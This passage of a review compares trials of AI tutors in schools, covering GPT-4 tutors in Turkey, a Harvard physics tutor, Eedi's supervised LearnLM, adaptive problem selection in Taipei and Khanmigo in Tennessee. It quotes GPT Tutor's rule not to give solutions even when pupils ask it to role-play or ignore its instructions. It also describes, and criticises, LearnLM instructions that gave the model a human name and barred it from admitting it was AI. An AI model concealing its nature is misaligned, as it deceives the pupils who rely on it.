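A learner who does well with a tutor's help may still be unable to do the work alone. To check for this, researchers had pupils at a large high school in Turkey practise mathematics with an AI tutor and then take an exam without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which also appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

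The trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils from ninth to eleventh grade, in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board. The pupils then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised. Marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

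Only the practice period differed between groups. The control classes had their notes and textbook. The other classes also had laptops with one of two chat tools running on GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had guidance from teachers and instructions to give only hints. The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups, but the school places most pupils in classes at random, so the groups were comparable. The main analysis covers 839 pupils and excludes honours classes, which the school does not fill at random, and pupils who did not complete a survey.

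### Two sets of instructions

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces both sets of instructions for one problem, which is to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base was given only the problem and a request to tutor the pupil through it and follow the pupil's instructions carefully. Following the pupil's instructions meant giving the answer if the pupil typed "What is the answer?"

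GPT Tutor's instructions included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps that lead to it. The original line has a slope of 2/3, and a parallel line has the same slope, so the new line is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to the answer. The teachers also described how to respond if a pupil made the likely mistake of taking the 2 in front of the x as the slope. If a pupil had not started, the tutor was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. It was never to give the full solution, even if a pupil asked it to play a role or ignore its instructions, but it could reveal the next step when a pupil was stuck. It also told pupils whether their answers were right.

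Teachers prepared notes like these for all 57 practice problems. The notes resemble AutoTutor's lists of expectations and misconceptions, but nobody had to write the tutor's lines or devise a way to recognise a correct reply.

### Why practice and exam results parted

| Group | Pupils | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 320 | 28.4% | 32.1% |
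| GPT Base | 242 | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 277 | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the two GPT groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each tool, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences. Relative to the control group, practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor, while exam scores were 17% lower with GPT Base. That 17% is a relative drop, equal to 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 SD. In a simple comparison of averages, which the researchers had planned before the trial, the drop was 3.5 points.

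GPT Tutor avoided this harm, but its pupils did no better in the exam than pupils with only a textbook and notes. The estimate is precise enough that an exam benefit of more than about two points, or 0.08 SD, is unlikely. A school that looked only at practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much GPT Tutor helped pupils learn.

The pupils also misjudged how the tools affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. AI help narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker pupils during practice, but not in the exam.

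The pupils' messages explain much of these results. Bastani and colleagues sorted the first message each pupil sent about each problem. In the first session with GPT Base, 38% of these messages repeated the question, 29% asked for the answer and only 8% asked for help. By the fourth session, the share asking for the answer had risen to 36%. With GPT Tutor, the most common first messages in the fourth session were an attempted answer (24%) and a request for help (22%). Pupils also sent GPT Tutor more messages and spent 13% longer with it. Some of this activity may have been less thoughtful than it looks, since an attempted answer can be a guess that the pupil wants checked, and many of the requests for help used the same stock sentence.

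GPT Base was also often wrong. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic slip in 8%. Its wrong methods lowered pupils' scores on the practice problems but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems, which suggests that the lower exam scores did not come from pupils learning wrong methods. Arithmetic slips, which pupils should have been able to spot, lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did. It seems many pupils copied the answers without reading them closely.

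This is cognitive offloading. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told FutureEd that students use AI "as an answer machine, not as a tool for learning". Students in the control group solved fewer practice problems but had to do the work themselves.

The same analysis suggests that practice scores were so much higher with GPT Tutor mostly because it had the right solutions. On problems that GPT Base always answered correctly, GPT Base raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points, about the same as GPT Tutor's 34. GPT Tutor more likely prevented the drop in exam scores by withholding the solutions from students, but the trial tested both features together and can't separate their effects.

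It is less clear why GPT Tutor's pupils gained nothing. One possibility is that they could ask for each step in turn and carry it out without ever deciding what to do next, a decision they had to make alone in the exam. Each exam came right after the practice, so the trial did not measure how much any group remembered a month later.

### Harvard's physics tutor

A trial at Harvard had a much more favourable result. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran it in autumn 2023 in a physics course for life-science students, and published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They compared an AI tutor with an "active-learning" class, which is a harder standard to beat than an ordinary lecture. In such a class, students work on problems together, and the lecturer gives them feedback and, after they have struggled for a while, short explanations.

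According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), 194 students took two lessons in consecutive weeks. In the first week, one group went to class while the other worked with the tutor at home, and in the second week they swapped. Each group had one lesson of each kind in this crossover design, so a stronger group or an easier lesson would raise the averages for the tutor and the class equally.

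Students took a test before and after each lesson. Starting from the same level, they scored an average of 4.4 after working with the tutor and 3.6 after the class. The Gazette reports that the gain with the tutor was about double the gain from the class, which implies a starting score of about 2.8 and gains of 1.6 and 0.8 points. Students also said they felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

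The tutor had little freedom over the content. According to The Hechinger Report, students worked on the same activities as in class, and Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use there. Its instructions were to keep replies brief, cover one step at a time, and have students try a problem before seeing the answer. Liang's blog post about the trial, *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, adds that the instructions contained step-by-step answers, so the model did not have to solve the physics itself. The Gazette describes the conversations as "pre-vetted", but only the instructions could have been vetted in advance, because the model composed its replies during the lesson.

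The test came straight after the lesson, which seriously limits the result. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) point this out in their review of earlier trials in *One Click Away*, and describe the evidence on such tutors as mostly short-term. Students might forget what they learned from the tutor faster or more slowly than what they worked out with classmates, and two lessons with immediate tests can't show which.

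It is also uncertain how much the conversation contributed. Students with the tutor worked alone, at home and at their own pace. Kestin and Miller count the pace among the tutor's advantages, since a class is too slow for some students and too fast for others. A third group, working at home with the same problems and Kestin's notes as plain text, would have shown whether reading could match the dialogue here, as it usually did in the AutoTutor experiments.

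Several differences could explain why students made a large gain in the Harvard trial and none in the Turkish one. Harvard's tutor introduced new material, while GPT Tutor helped with practice after a teacher had gone over the topic with everyone. The Harvard students were also older and attended a very selective university. Kestin and Miller recommend using the tutor to introduce topics, which would free class time for harder problems and group work.

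### What teachers wrote and what the model did

In both tutors, teachers chose the problems and wrote the solutions and the advice on feedback. The model interpreted what the student typed, chose which part of this material to use and put it into words. This approach keeps much of a scripted tutor's accuracy and handles unexpected wording far better, but it cannot guarantee what the tutor will say, as a script can. Bastani and colleagues say only that GPT-4 "will typically avoid" giving the solution.

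Both tutors also withheld answers, but to different degrees. GPT Tutor was told never to give the full solution, while Harvard's tutor could reveal an answer once the student had tried. Neither trial compared two tutors that differed only in when they gave answers, so neither isolated the effect of this choice. England's official standards for AI in schools now also cover it.

Withholding answers may help students learn. Microsoft's 2025 research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, warns that students who depend too much on chatbots may remember less, and that general tools without scaffolding can harm critical thinking. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) contrast today's AI systems with a good mentor, who cares more about a person's growth than about immediate results. But students can also learn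 from explanations given outright, as those who read AutoTutor's matched lessons did. The Turkish pupils seem to have done worse because they could get marks for an answer without understanding it. A full solution might do no harm if the pupil then had to solve a similar problem alone before moving on.

Both trials used models that developers have long since replaced. A current model would rarely make mistakes on school mathematics, so an open chat like GPT Base would probably raise practice scores far more than it did in 2023. There is little reason to expect better exam scores, because GPT Base's errors do not seem to have been the main cause of the drop. Pupils might even copy more if the answers were always right. Newer models also follow instructions more reliably, which should help a tutor like GPT Tutor. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pools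 many studies and found no significant difference in learning between model versions, but the versions it discusses, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are both old.

### Rules that keep the model on course

In the Turkish and Harvard tutors, only written instructions controlled the conversation, and a model may not follow them. A hybrid system leaves some decisions to ordinary program code, which always follows its rules. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (Sharma, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a summer camp where children designed and programmed robots. It asks questions rather than teaching, and the questions cover the children's goals and plans, what they have done, what they have changed and why, and how they feel about it.

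The rules fix the topics, their order and the exact wording of the main questions. They also handle every choice a child makes from a menu, such as yes or no. The small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is used only when a child answers in their own words. It first checks whether the answer is relevant and detailed enough, using sample answers written for each question. If the answer passes, the rules move on to the next question. If not, the model writes a follow-up question. It can write up to three follow-ups before the rules move on.

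One child answered "coding" when asked what they had got done that day. A fully scripted agent would have had to accept this or repeat the question. The model asked what the child had been coding, and the child wrote, "I coded my robot to move and say word problems."

Nine children aged 9 to 13 used the agent for about six minutes each. The model wrote 24 follow-up questions, and nine led to fuller answers. The researchers disagreed with 13 of its roughly 90 judgements, nearly always because it had accepted an answer with too little detail. For example, it counted "because" as a complete reply to a question that asked for a reason.

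Four of the follow-ups failed because the model did not understand the camp. When a child said they had worked on "your hair and your lashes", it replied that this didn't seem to be about their work, although hair and lashes were part of the robot designs. Another eleven failed because the model misread the child's mood. When one child wrote "leave me alone", the model replied by asking for "just one small thing" about their day. Several children complained that it asked too many questions or kept repeating them.

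Some of these failures suggest dividing the work differently between rules and the model. A rule could easily catch a refusal as plain as "leave me alone" and end the conversation without relying on the model's judgement. Deciding whether "your hair and your lashes" counts as work on a robot does need a model, along with notes on what the children are making, similar to those the teachers wrote in Turkey. The study had no comparison group and did not measure learning, so it cannot show whether the hybrid is better than a plain script or an open chat.

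### Choosing the next problem

The chat model does not have to decide the order of the problems either. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who led the Turkish trial with Sungu, also worked on this one. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was meant to withhold answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, or to software that chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

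Earlier software of this kind estimates what a student knows from right and wrong answers. This works poorly for programming, because almost everyone's first attempt fails, often over a typing error, so the estimates would show no one learning. The Taipei system uses a language model to compare successive versions of a student's code and count the serious attempts, ignoring changes that only tidy the spacing. The model also rates the student's conversations with the chatbot, scoring questions about what a line of code does higher than requests for the answer.

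From this evidence, the software estimates three numbers for each student: how well they do at the start of a topic, how well they could eventually do, and how fast they improve. It keeps many possible combinations of these numbers, each with a probability, and updates them after every problem:

new probability of a combination ∝ old probability × chance that such a student would have done what this one did

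In an invented example, the software starts with a 50% probability that a student is a slow learner rather than a fast one, and the student then needs four serious attempts at a problem. If fast learners need that many 10% of the time and slow learners 40%, the probability that the student is a slow learner rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 80%. The software then simulates many possible sequences of upcoming problems, selects the one that should lead to the best performance, and sets its first problem. After the student solves it, the software repeats the process.

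This requires many problems, and the course had 40 for each of its ten modules. GPT-4o drafted them from the course materials, a program checked that the solutions worked, and teaching assistants edited the problems before any student saw them.

On the final exam, taken on paper without devices, students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher than those with the fixed order. The gain was 0.22 SD for beginners and close to zero for students who already knew some Python, which makes sense if a fixed order suits the average student and leaves beginners behind. Chung and colleagues analysed 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding students who had dropped out, those they suspected of cheating, and some others. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

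They equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, reasoning that students in high-performing countries gain 0.2 to 0.3 SD in a year. That comparison is generous because the yearly figure comes from broad measures of skill, while this exam covered only the course itself, which tends to make effects look larger. A gain of 0.15 SD is still substantial for a change that required no extra teaching time, especially as the other group also had an AI tutor. Because both groups had one, the trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

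Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive order spent longer on them and made more attempts. Statistically, this extra effort accounts for nearly all of the gain, although students who chose to work harder may also have differed in unmeasured ways. Students in the adaptive group asked the chatbot for explanations more often and for answers less often, and their conversations received higher ratings. The chatbot and its instructions were identical in both groups, so the better conversations came from giving students problems that suited them.

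## The Eedi trial: prepared hints, human tutors and a supervised model

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial that compared reading prepared help with discussing it, a comparison the Harvard trial did not make. The trial ran in 2025 on Eedi, a mathematics platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use. Pupils who answered a question wrongly received either a prepared hint about the mistake or a live chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others a tutor checked messages drafted by LearnLM, a family of language models that Google has trained further for teaching.

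### From a wrong answer to the next topic

Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each of the three wrong options corresponds to a common misconception. A pupil's wrong answer therefore indicates the probable misconception, and the platform can show a hint written for it. Pupils type nothing, so there is no free text to misinterpret.

The trial lasted seven weeks and involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools, who already used Eedi for an hour a week. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to hints and 74 to tutoring. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group needed help, the platform randomly chose between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a tutor supervising. The same pupil could have both kinds of chat, so differences between pupils should have little effect on the comparison between the two kinds. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, both tutored alone and supervised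 LearnLM.

The path through each short unit was the same for everyone:

1. The pupil gets the first question wrong and receives a hint or a chat.
2. The pupil tries the same question again.
3. If that fails, the pupil gets up to two attempts at a new question on the same topic.
4. The pupil goes on to the next unit, which builds on the last one, and answers its first question without help.

For each chat, LearnLM received the question, the pupil's answer, an explanation of the likely misconception and the correct solution. The Turkish and Harvard tutors received similar material. LearnLM's instructions were to ask short Socratic questions, one at a time, and not to give the answer. A human tutor could approve, edit or replace each draft before the pupil saw it.

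### What pupils knew about the writer

When pupils agreed to take part, the researchers told them that their tutors might rely on AI support, but nothing on the screen during lessons showed which chats involved LearnLM. The model's instructions gave it a human name and barred it from revealing to students that it was a bot or using the words "bot" and "AI". One sample reply to a rude pupil included "please remember you are speaking to a real person!"

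Hiding who wrote the messages made the experiment cleaner, because pupils could not try harder or give up sooner based on who they thought was helping them. The line about a real person was also partly true, since a tutor read every message and took responsibility for it. But a pupil who asked whether a machine was writing would probably have got an evasive or false reply, unless the tutor stepped in. A general warning on a consent form is a weak substitute for an honest answer, and the same instructions would be plainly deceptive in a school that ran the model without a supervisor. The secrecy also limits how well the results apply to such a school, because pupils who know they are talking to software might take its questions less seriously or be less embarrassed by wrong answers.

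### Why the gap shrinks

| Help after the mistake | Correct on the retry | Correct on the retry or a follow-up | Correct on the next topic's first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared hint | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) |
| Human tutor | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

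The figures allow for pupils' performance before the trial. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, meaning each has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the data and the researchers' assumptions.

Both kinds of chat beat the hint by more than 25 points on the retry, but by only 5 to 10 points on the next topic. The retry favours chat because the conversation is about the same question the pupil will answer again, and it often continues until the pupil has found the answer. Hints are also easy to ignore. Craig Barton, Eedi's head of education, describes a hint in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* as a sentence that pupils can click past in two seconds. Even so, pupils with hints did much better than the 33.3% they would have got by ruling out their first answer and guessing.

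On the next topic, pupils answered a question that nobody had discussed with them. Success on such a question depends on their wider knowledge of mathematics, which a few minutes of chat can hardly change. Pupils who had needed no help on the previous unit got 69.0% of these questions right, and pupils given hints scored 12.8 points lower, so the room for improvement was limited. Pupils with human tutors made up about a third of that gap, and those with supervised LearnLM made up more than three-quarters.

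The comparison between chats and hints is less reliable than the one between the two kinds of chat, because pupils could cancel a chat before it started and the researchers then counted the case as a hint. If less motivated pupils cancelled more often, hints would look less effective than they are. (The problem is greater with tools that pupils seldom open, such as Khanmigo in Tennessee.) Before the adjustment for earlier performance, pupils with human tutors did 8.4 points better on the next topic than pupils given hints. The adjustment reduced this difference to 4.6 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +9.7, so even human tutors' advantage over hints is uncertain on this measure.

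*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop. Of more than 800 papers, it found only 20 with strong causal evidence. In those 20, pupils did better while they had AI to help them, but results were mixed once they worked alone.

### A lead of 5.5 points

LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic attracted the most attention. It was 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the data are compatible with a large advantage, no difference or a small disadvantage. The intervals for the two groups in the table overlap, but as a reply on Eedi's newsletter points out, overlap alone doesn't show whether the groups differ, and the interval for the difference is more relevant. The researchers calculate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

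There are other reasons to treat the lead as only suggestive. It amounts to about 18 extra correct answers among the 328 that followed a LearnLM chat. It was the largest of three differences, and the other two were only 1.8 and 0.4 points. The analysis also includes only pupils who reached the next topic on the same day, as they did after 75% of the human chats and 70% of the LearnLM chats. If LearnLM's chats left some slower pupils without time to go on, those who did go on would have been a slightly stronger group.

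If LearnLM's lead is real, a difference in teaching style may explain it. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, thinks the human tutors tended to identify the misconception and fix it as fast as they could, while LearnLM made pupils find their own mistake. The tutors' accounts fit this. One recalled that before the trial "my main goal was to identify their misconception myself". All five tutors the researchers interviewed mentioned the model's Socratic questions, and three said they had learned something from supervising it. If they applied what they learned to their own chats, the trial would have underestimated LearnLM's advantage.

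Extra time is another possible explanation that the trial can't rule out. In The 74's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds*, Groot said that pupils had longer conversations when the model was involved. The trial paper gives averages of 5.1 minutes for supervised chats and 3.9 for human ones, although it is inconsistent about whether these come from the trial or from a later simulation in which tutors played the pupils. An extra minute on a topic might help pupils whether a person or the model asks the questions, or it might do nothing, as AutoTutor's longer sessions suggest. To find out, researchers would need to give human tutors the same amount of time, and perhaps the same style of questioning.

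### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or replace an emoji. The audit found no harmful content and five factual errors (0.14% of the drafts). Most of the errors were misreadings of the conversation rather than mathematical mistakes. In one, the model told a pupil who had chosen "Impossible" that they had chosen "Certain". In another, it used a Chinese word for triangles in an English sentence.

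The count of five errors is probably a minimum, because the paper describes the search as a review of the drafts that tutors had changed, which would miss any error a tutor approved without noticing. Tutors also made 33.6% of their changes, about 310 messages, to improve factual or contextual clarity. A draft without errors can still confuse a pupil. One asked what subtracting 0 from 20 "tells you in this context", and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class.

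Daisy Christodoulou, in No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, estimates that at this error rate a pupil would meet about 12 errors a year. This assumes 50 messages in every maths lesson, far more than the eight or so turns of a typical Eedi chat. She is impressed by the rate but notes that the human tutors removed the errors before pupils saw them, so the results don't include any harm those errors might have caused.

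The most common reason for a change was pace, at 44.3%. LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had had enough. One tutor imitated a typical pupil's response to another request to explain a correct answer: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another said pupils often became frustrated and lost all interest in the question, so she overrode the model. Barton adds that the larger edits tended to come at the end of a chat, when the tutor could tell the pupil was ready to return to the lesson.

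This was partly due to the model's instructions. When a pupil had the right answer, they allowed the model either to end the chat or to "dig deeper" in case the pupil was guessing. Digging deeper can be right because a lucky guess is quite likely with four options, and a pupil who can't explain the answer may fail on the next topic. But a pupil who does understand will find the extra question tiresome. Experienced teachers judge which to do from small signs of impatience or doubt, and LearnLM judged it badly enough that tutors stepped in about 400 times. A LearnLM model had also withheld too much in the simulated lessons of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, but the tutors in the Eedi trial could keep this problem from doing much harm.

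Another 19.5% of the changes concerned tone or persona. The instructions had asked for "a creative variety" of emojis, but tutors toned them down, and one thought they came across as "a bit fake". Tutors also added personal touches. One liked to greet a pupil she had already helped twice, which LearnLM could not do because it received no record of earlier chats. A developer could easily supply that record, but it is less clear that pupils would value being remembered by a program, or that a program should encourage them to.

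### Taking away the supervisor

A teacher checked every message LearnLM drafted, so the trial tested human tutoring with AI drafts and cannot show how well LearnLM would teach alone. One of Christodoulou's readers observed that someone revised LearnLM's messages but not the human tutors' own. Supervision also stopped small faults from building up over a conversation. Without it, the chats with impatient pupils would have gone on longer, and some of those pupils would presumably have quit. Liz Cohen of the education group 50CAN told The 74 that frustrated pupils give up more readily with an AI tutor.

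Yet most of the possible savings depend on removing the supervisor. In the simulation, tutors handled an average of 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM's drafts and 2.3 without them. Because the supervised chats took longer, tutors' output rose only from about 35 to 41 chats an hour. The estimated cost per chat fell from £1.00 to £0.86. Nearly all of the £0.86 was the tutor's pay, and the model cost less than half a penny.

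Eedi's *LEARN* nevertheless advertises an AI tutor "as effective as our best human tutors at a fraction of the cost". According to the same page, human tutors approve each response, and with that check the cost is about six-sevenths that of human tutors. Eedi sells the platform and Google makes the model, and their staff designed the trial, ran it and analysed the results. Eedi's press release announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support, a stronger claim than the result can justify, because its interval includes zero. Eedi's *Launched* is more careful and calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions". The paper itself publishes the full instructions, the errors and the unadjusted results, which made much of this criticism possible.

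Later direct comparisons of AI and human tutors have had conflicting results. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors among 2,383 participants learning material from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported that AI mathematics teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) highlights one AI tool's difficulty in giving pupils good feedback. LearnLM's main weakness was also something other than accuracy.

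The trial also did not measure lasting learning. Its final measure was a single multiple-choice question on the same day, and a later test could not have separated the effects of human and AI help because pupils switched between them. Seven weeks may be too short in any case. Barton describes an earlier two-year trial of Eedi's ordinary platform with 3,448 pupils, which found no clear benefit after six months but a benefit of about 0.3 SD after two years. A second trial of the platform found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

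Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger study of the AI tutor in April 2026, with 1,525 pupils in ten schools. According to Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil keeps the same kind of help throughout and takes a standardized mathematics test at the start and end. One group's AI tutor has information only about the current question, while another's also has the pupil's history. This design should give a much better measure of learning, but human tutors still check every message.

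A trial led from Harvard comes closer to testing the model on its own. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes a version of Eedi in which the AI starts a conversation after a wrong answer and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. It doesn't mention anyone approving the AI's messages. The trial covers 28 schools and about 15,000 pupils, and runs until June 2027. Because it compares year groups with and without Eedi, it will measure the effect of the whole platform, not just the conversations. *EEF launches three landmark studies* (Education Endowment Foundation) announces trials in England for 2027 that neither Google nor Eedi will run, including one of Gemini's Guided Learning for maths homework.

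## Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools

On Eedi, pupils got help as soon as they gave a wrong answer. Many AI tutors instead help only when the pupil asks, as Khanmigo did when Khan Academy launched it in 2023. Khan Academy, a non-profit website of lessons and practice problems, built the tutor on GPT-4 after OpenAI gave it early access. In a TED talk that year, recalled in the Miami Herald, founder Sal Khan spoke of giving every student on the planet an "amazing personal tutor".

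Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The pupils were behind in mathematics and attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued as before.

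Khan Academy used each pupil's latest score on the district's mathematics test to choose problems at the right level. Pupils could open Khanmigo with one click on a chat icon on the same page, and could click suggested requests instead of typing their own. Khanmigo replied with hints, questions and step-by-step prompts about the current problem, and was configured not to give answers.

In 14 of the 18 schools, the control classes used other practice software, such as Waggle or IXL, often alongside worksheets and small-group teaching. None of this software included conversational AI.

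### A small gain, and where 0.14 comes from

| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of being assigned to Khan Academy with Khanmigo | 0.020 SD | 0.084 SD | 0.062 SD |
| Implied effect of a full year in the programme | 0.024 SD | 0.142 SD | 0.089 SD |

Practice time nearly doubled between the years, from 5.7 to 10.8 hours per assigned pupil, which may explain the better results in the second year, though the difference in results between the years was not statistically significant. Of the three effects in the top row, only the second year's was significant. The analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which pooled all five terms, found a gain of 1.3 national percentile points per term. That gain was significant on their main test but narrowly missed significance on a stricter one.

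The second row of the table adjusts for pupils who left the remedial sessions once their scores had risen enough. By spring 2026, 40% of the pupils in the study had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed the pupils Khan Academy had helped most, but keeping them lowers the intention-to-treat effect in the top row. Assigned pupils were in the programme for about 60% of the second year, so the second row divides the top row's 0.084 by 0.6 to get 0.14. This assumes that the programme did nothing for pupils after they left. If some of the benefit lasted, 0.14 is too high.

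Khan writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" the figure of 0.14. He fairly points out that the trial compared Khan Academy with rival products rather than with nothing, and that most school districts face a choice between products. But he describes 0.14 as the result for pupils who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year, a comparison the researchers deliberately avoided. The figure also comes from the better of the two years, and the equivalent for both years is 0.089.

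An effect of 0.06 SD is well below the 0.16 SD that Kraft and colleagues found for large human tutoring programmes. But the software cost about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

### Practice or conversation?

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from Khanmigo, because pupils in the chosen grades received the tutor together with a new set of problems and a new way of matching problems to their level. Separating these effects would have required another group that used Khan Academy without the chat.

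Oreopoulos and Low think that ordinary practice accounts for most of the gain, partly because Khan Academy seems to work about as well without the tutor. They estimate a gain of 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, led by Taryn Eames, found 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used the time most efficiently. The results match only roughly, and the Eames study also found smaller gains per hour for weaker pupils, so Khanmigo may have contributed to the above-average result. The supervised sessions or chance could equally explain it, since the new estimate is imprecise.

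In the Khan Academy group, pupils who mastered more skills each week made more progress. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo also made slightly more progress, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the skills each pupil had mastered. The link would also disappear if Khanmigo helped pupils to master skills and those skills raised their scores, so this is weaker evidence against the tutor than it may seem.

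The best reason to credit practice is that pupils talked to Khanmigo so little.

### What pupils wrote

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils to records of their exercises. Of these pupils, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, counting clicks on suggested requests. But the median pupil contacted it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. One pupil in ten contacted it in at least half of the sessions with a mistake. When pupils started a conversation after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

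The researchers sorted the messages into five kinds. The examples are theirs, with the wording slightly altered to protect pupils' privacy.

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
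| Little effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off the subject | 9.3% | "can you write an essay about the history of pizza" |

The short answers are hard to judge. A pupil who types "6 x 8" when asked how they got 48 has answered the Socratic tutor's question but hasn't explained why they multiplied. The messages in the third row are the clearest sign of pupils thinking aloud. Pupils averaged about 24 of these over the year, or roughly one for every two days of practice.

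Some pupils who ignored Khanmigo may still have got help from the teacher in the room, because each teacher had only a handful of pupils. The message records would not show when a pupil asked the teacher for help.

### Why so few asked for help

Some pupils may not know what to ask. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that "Students aren't great at asking questions well". A pupil who is lost in a problem about slopes may not understand enough to say which part is confusing. But pupils also rarely used the suggested requests, which took one click and no typing, so this can only be part of the explanation.

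Oreopoulos and Low put more weight on pupils' tendency to avoid help. Asking takes immediate effort for a later, uncertain benefit, and a single mistake hardly seems worth asking about. Struggling pupils are also the least likely to seek help unprompted. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

Others disliked being refused the answer. One pupil told Khanmigo to "just give me it", since the answer was already marked wrong and there was no point in doing it again. A Proof Points column reported that students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers, according to a summary on the web page for Oreopoulos and Low's paper. The paper's figures don't really support this. Pupils still in the remedial sessions averaged about 2.6 chats a week in both autumn 2025 and spring 2026, although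 termly averages could hide a drop in the first few weeks. In the Turkish trial, pupils sent more messages to the tutor that withheld solutions than to the one that gave them. Still, some Tennessee pupils may have expected a refusal and never written to Khanmigo, and only a comparison with a version that gave answers could show how many.

Having to click to open the chat does not seem to have deterred many pupils. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the software so that the chat opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. After the change, pupils were no more likely to write in the chat, even when they had made a mistake, and their conversations did not get longer. This was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomized one, but if the click had been putting pupils off, they should have sent many more messages once it was removed.

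Khan had already said that the tutor was "a non-event" for most students. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he concedes that the first version did not improve learning as much as he and others had hoped, and describes a redesign. Khanmigo now asks pupils to explain how they reached an answer, though they can still decline. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, the tutor also receives information about which skills a pupil has mastered, so it can offer to review earlier ones. Khan Academy planned to give the new version to all its partner districts in summer 2026, after the trial ended.

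The redesign could still succeed even though the January change failed, because it asks pupils a direct question about their own working, whereas an open chat window leaves them to start the conversation. It is less certain that pupils will answer thoughtfully, since they answered many of the old Khanmigo's questions with only a number.

### Help that starts by itself

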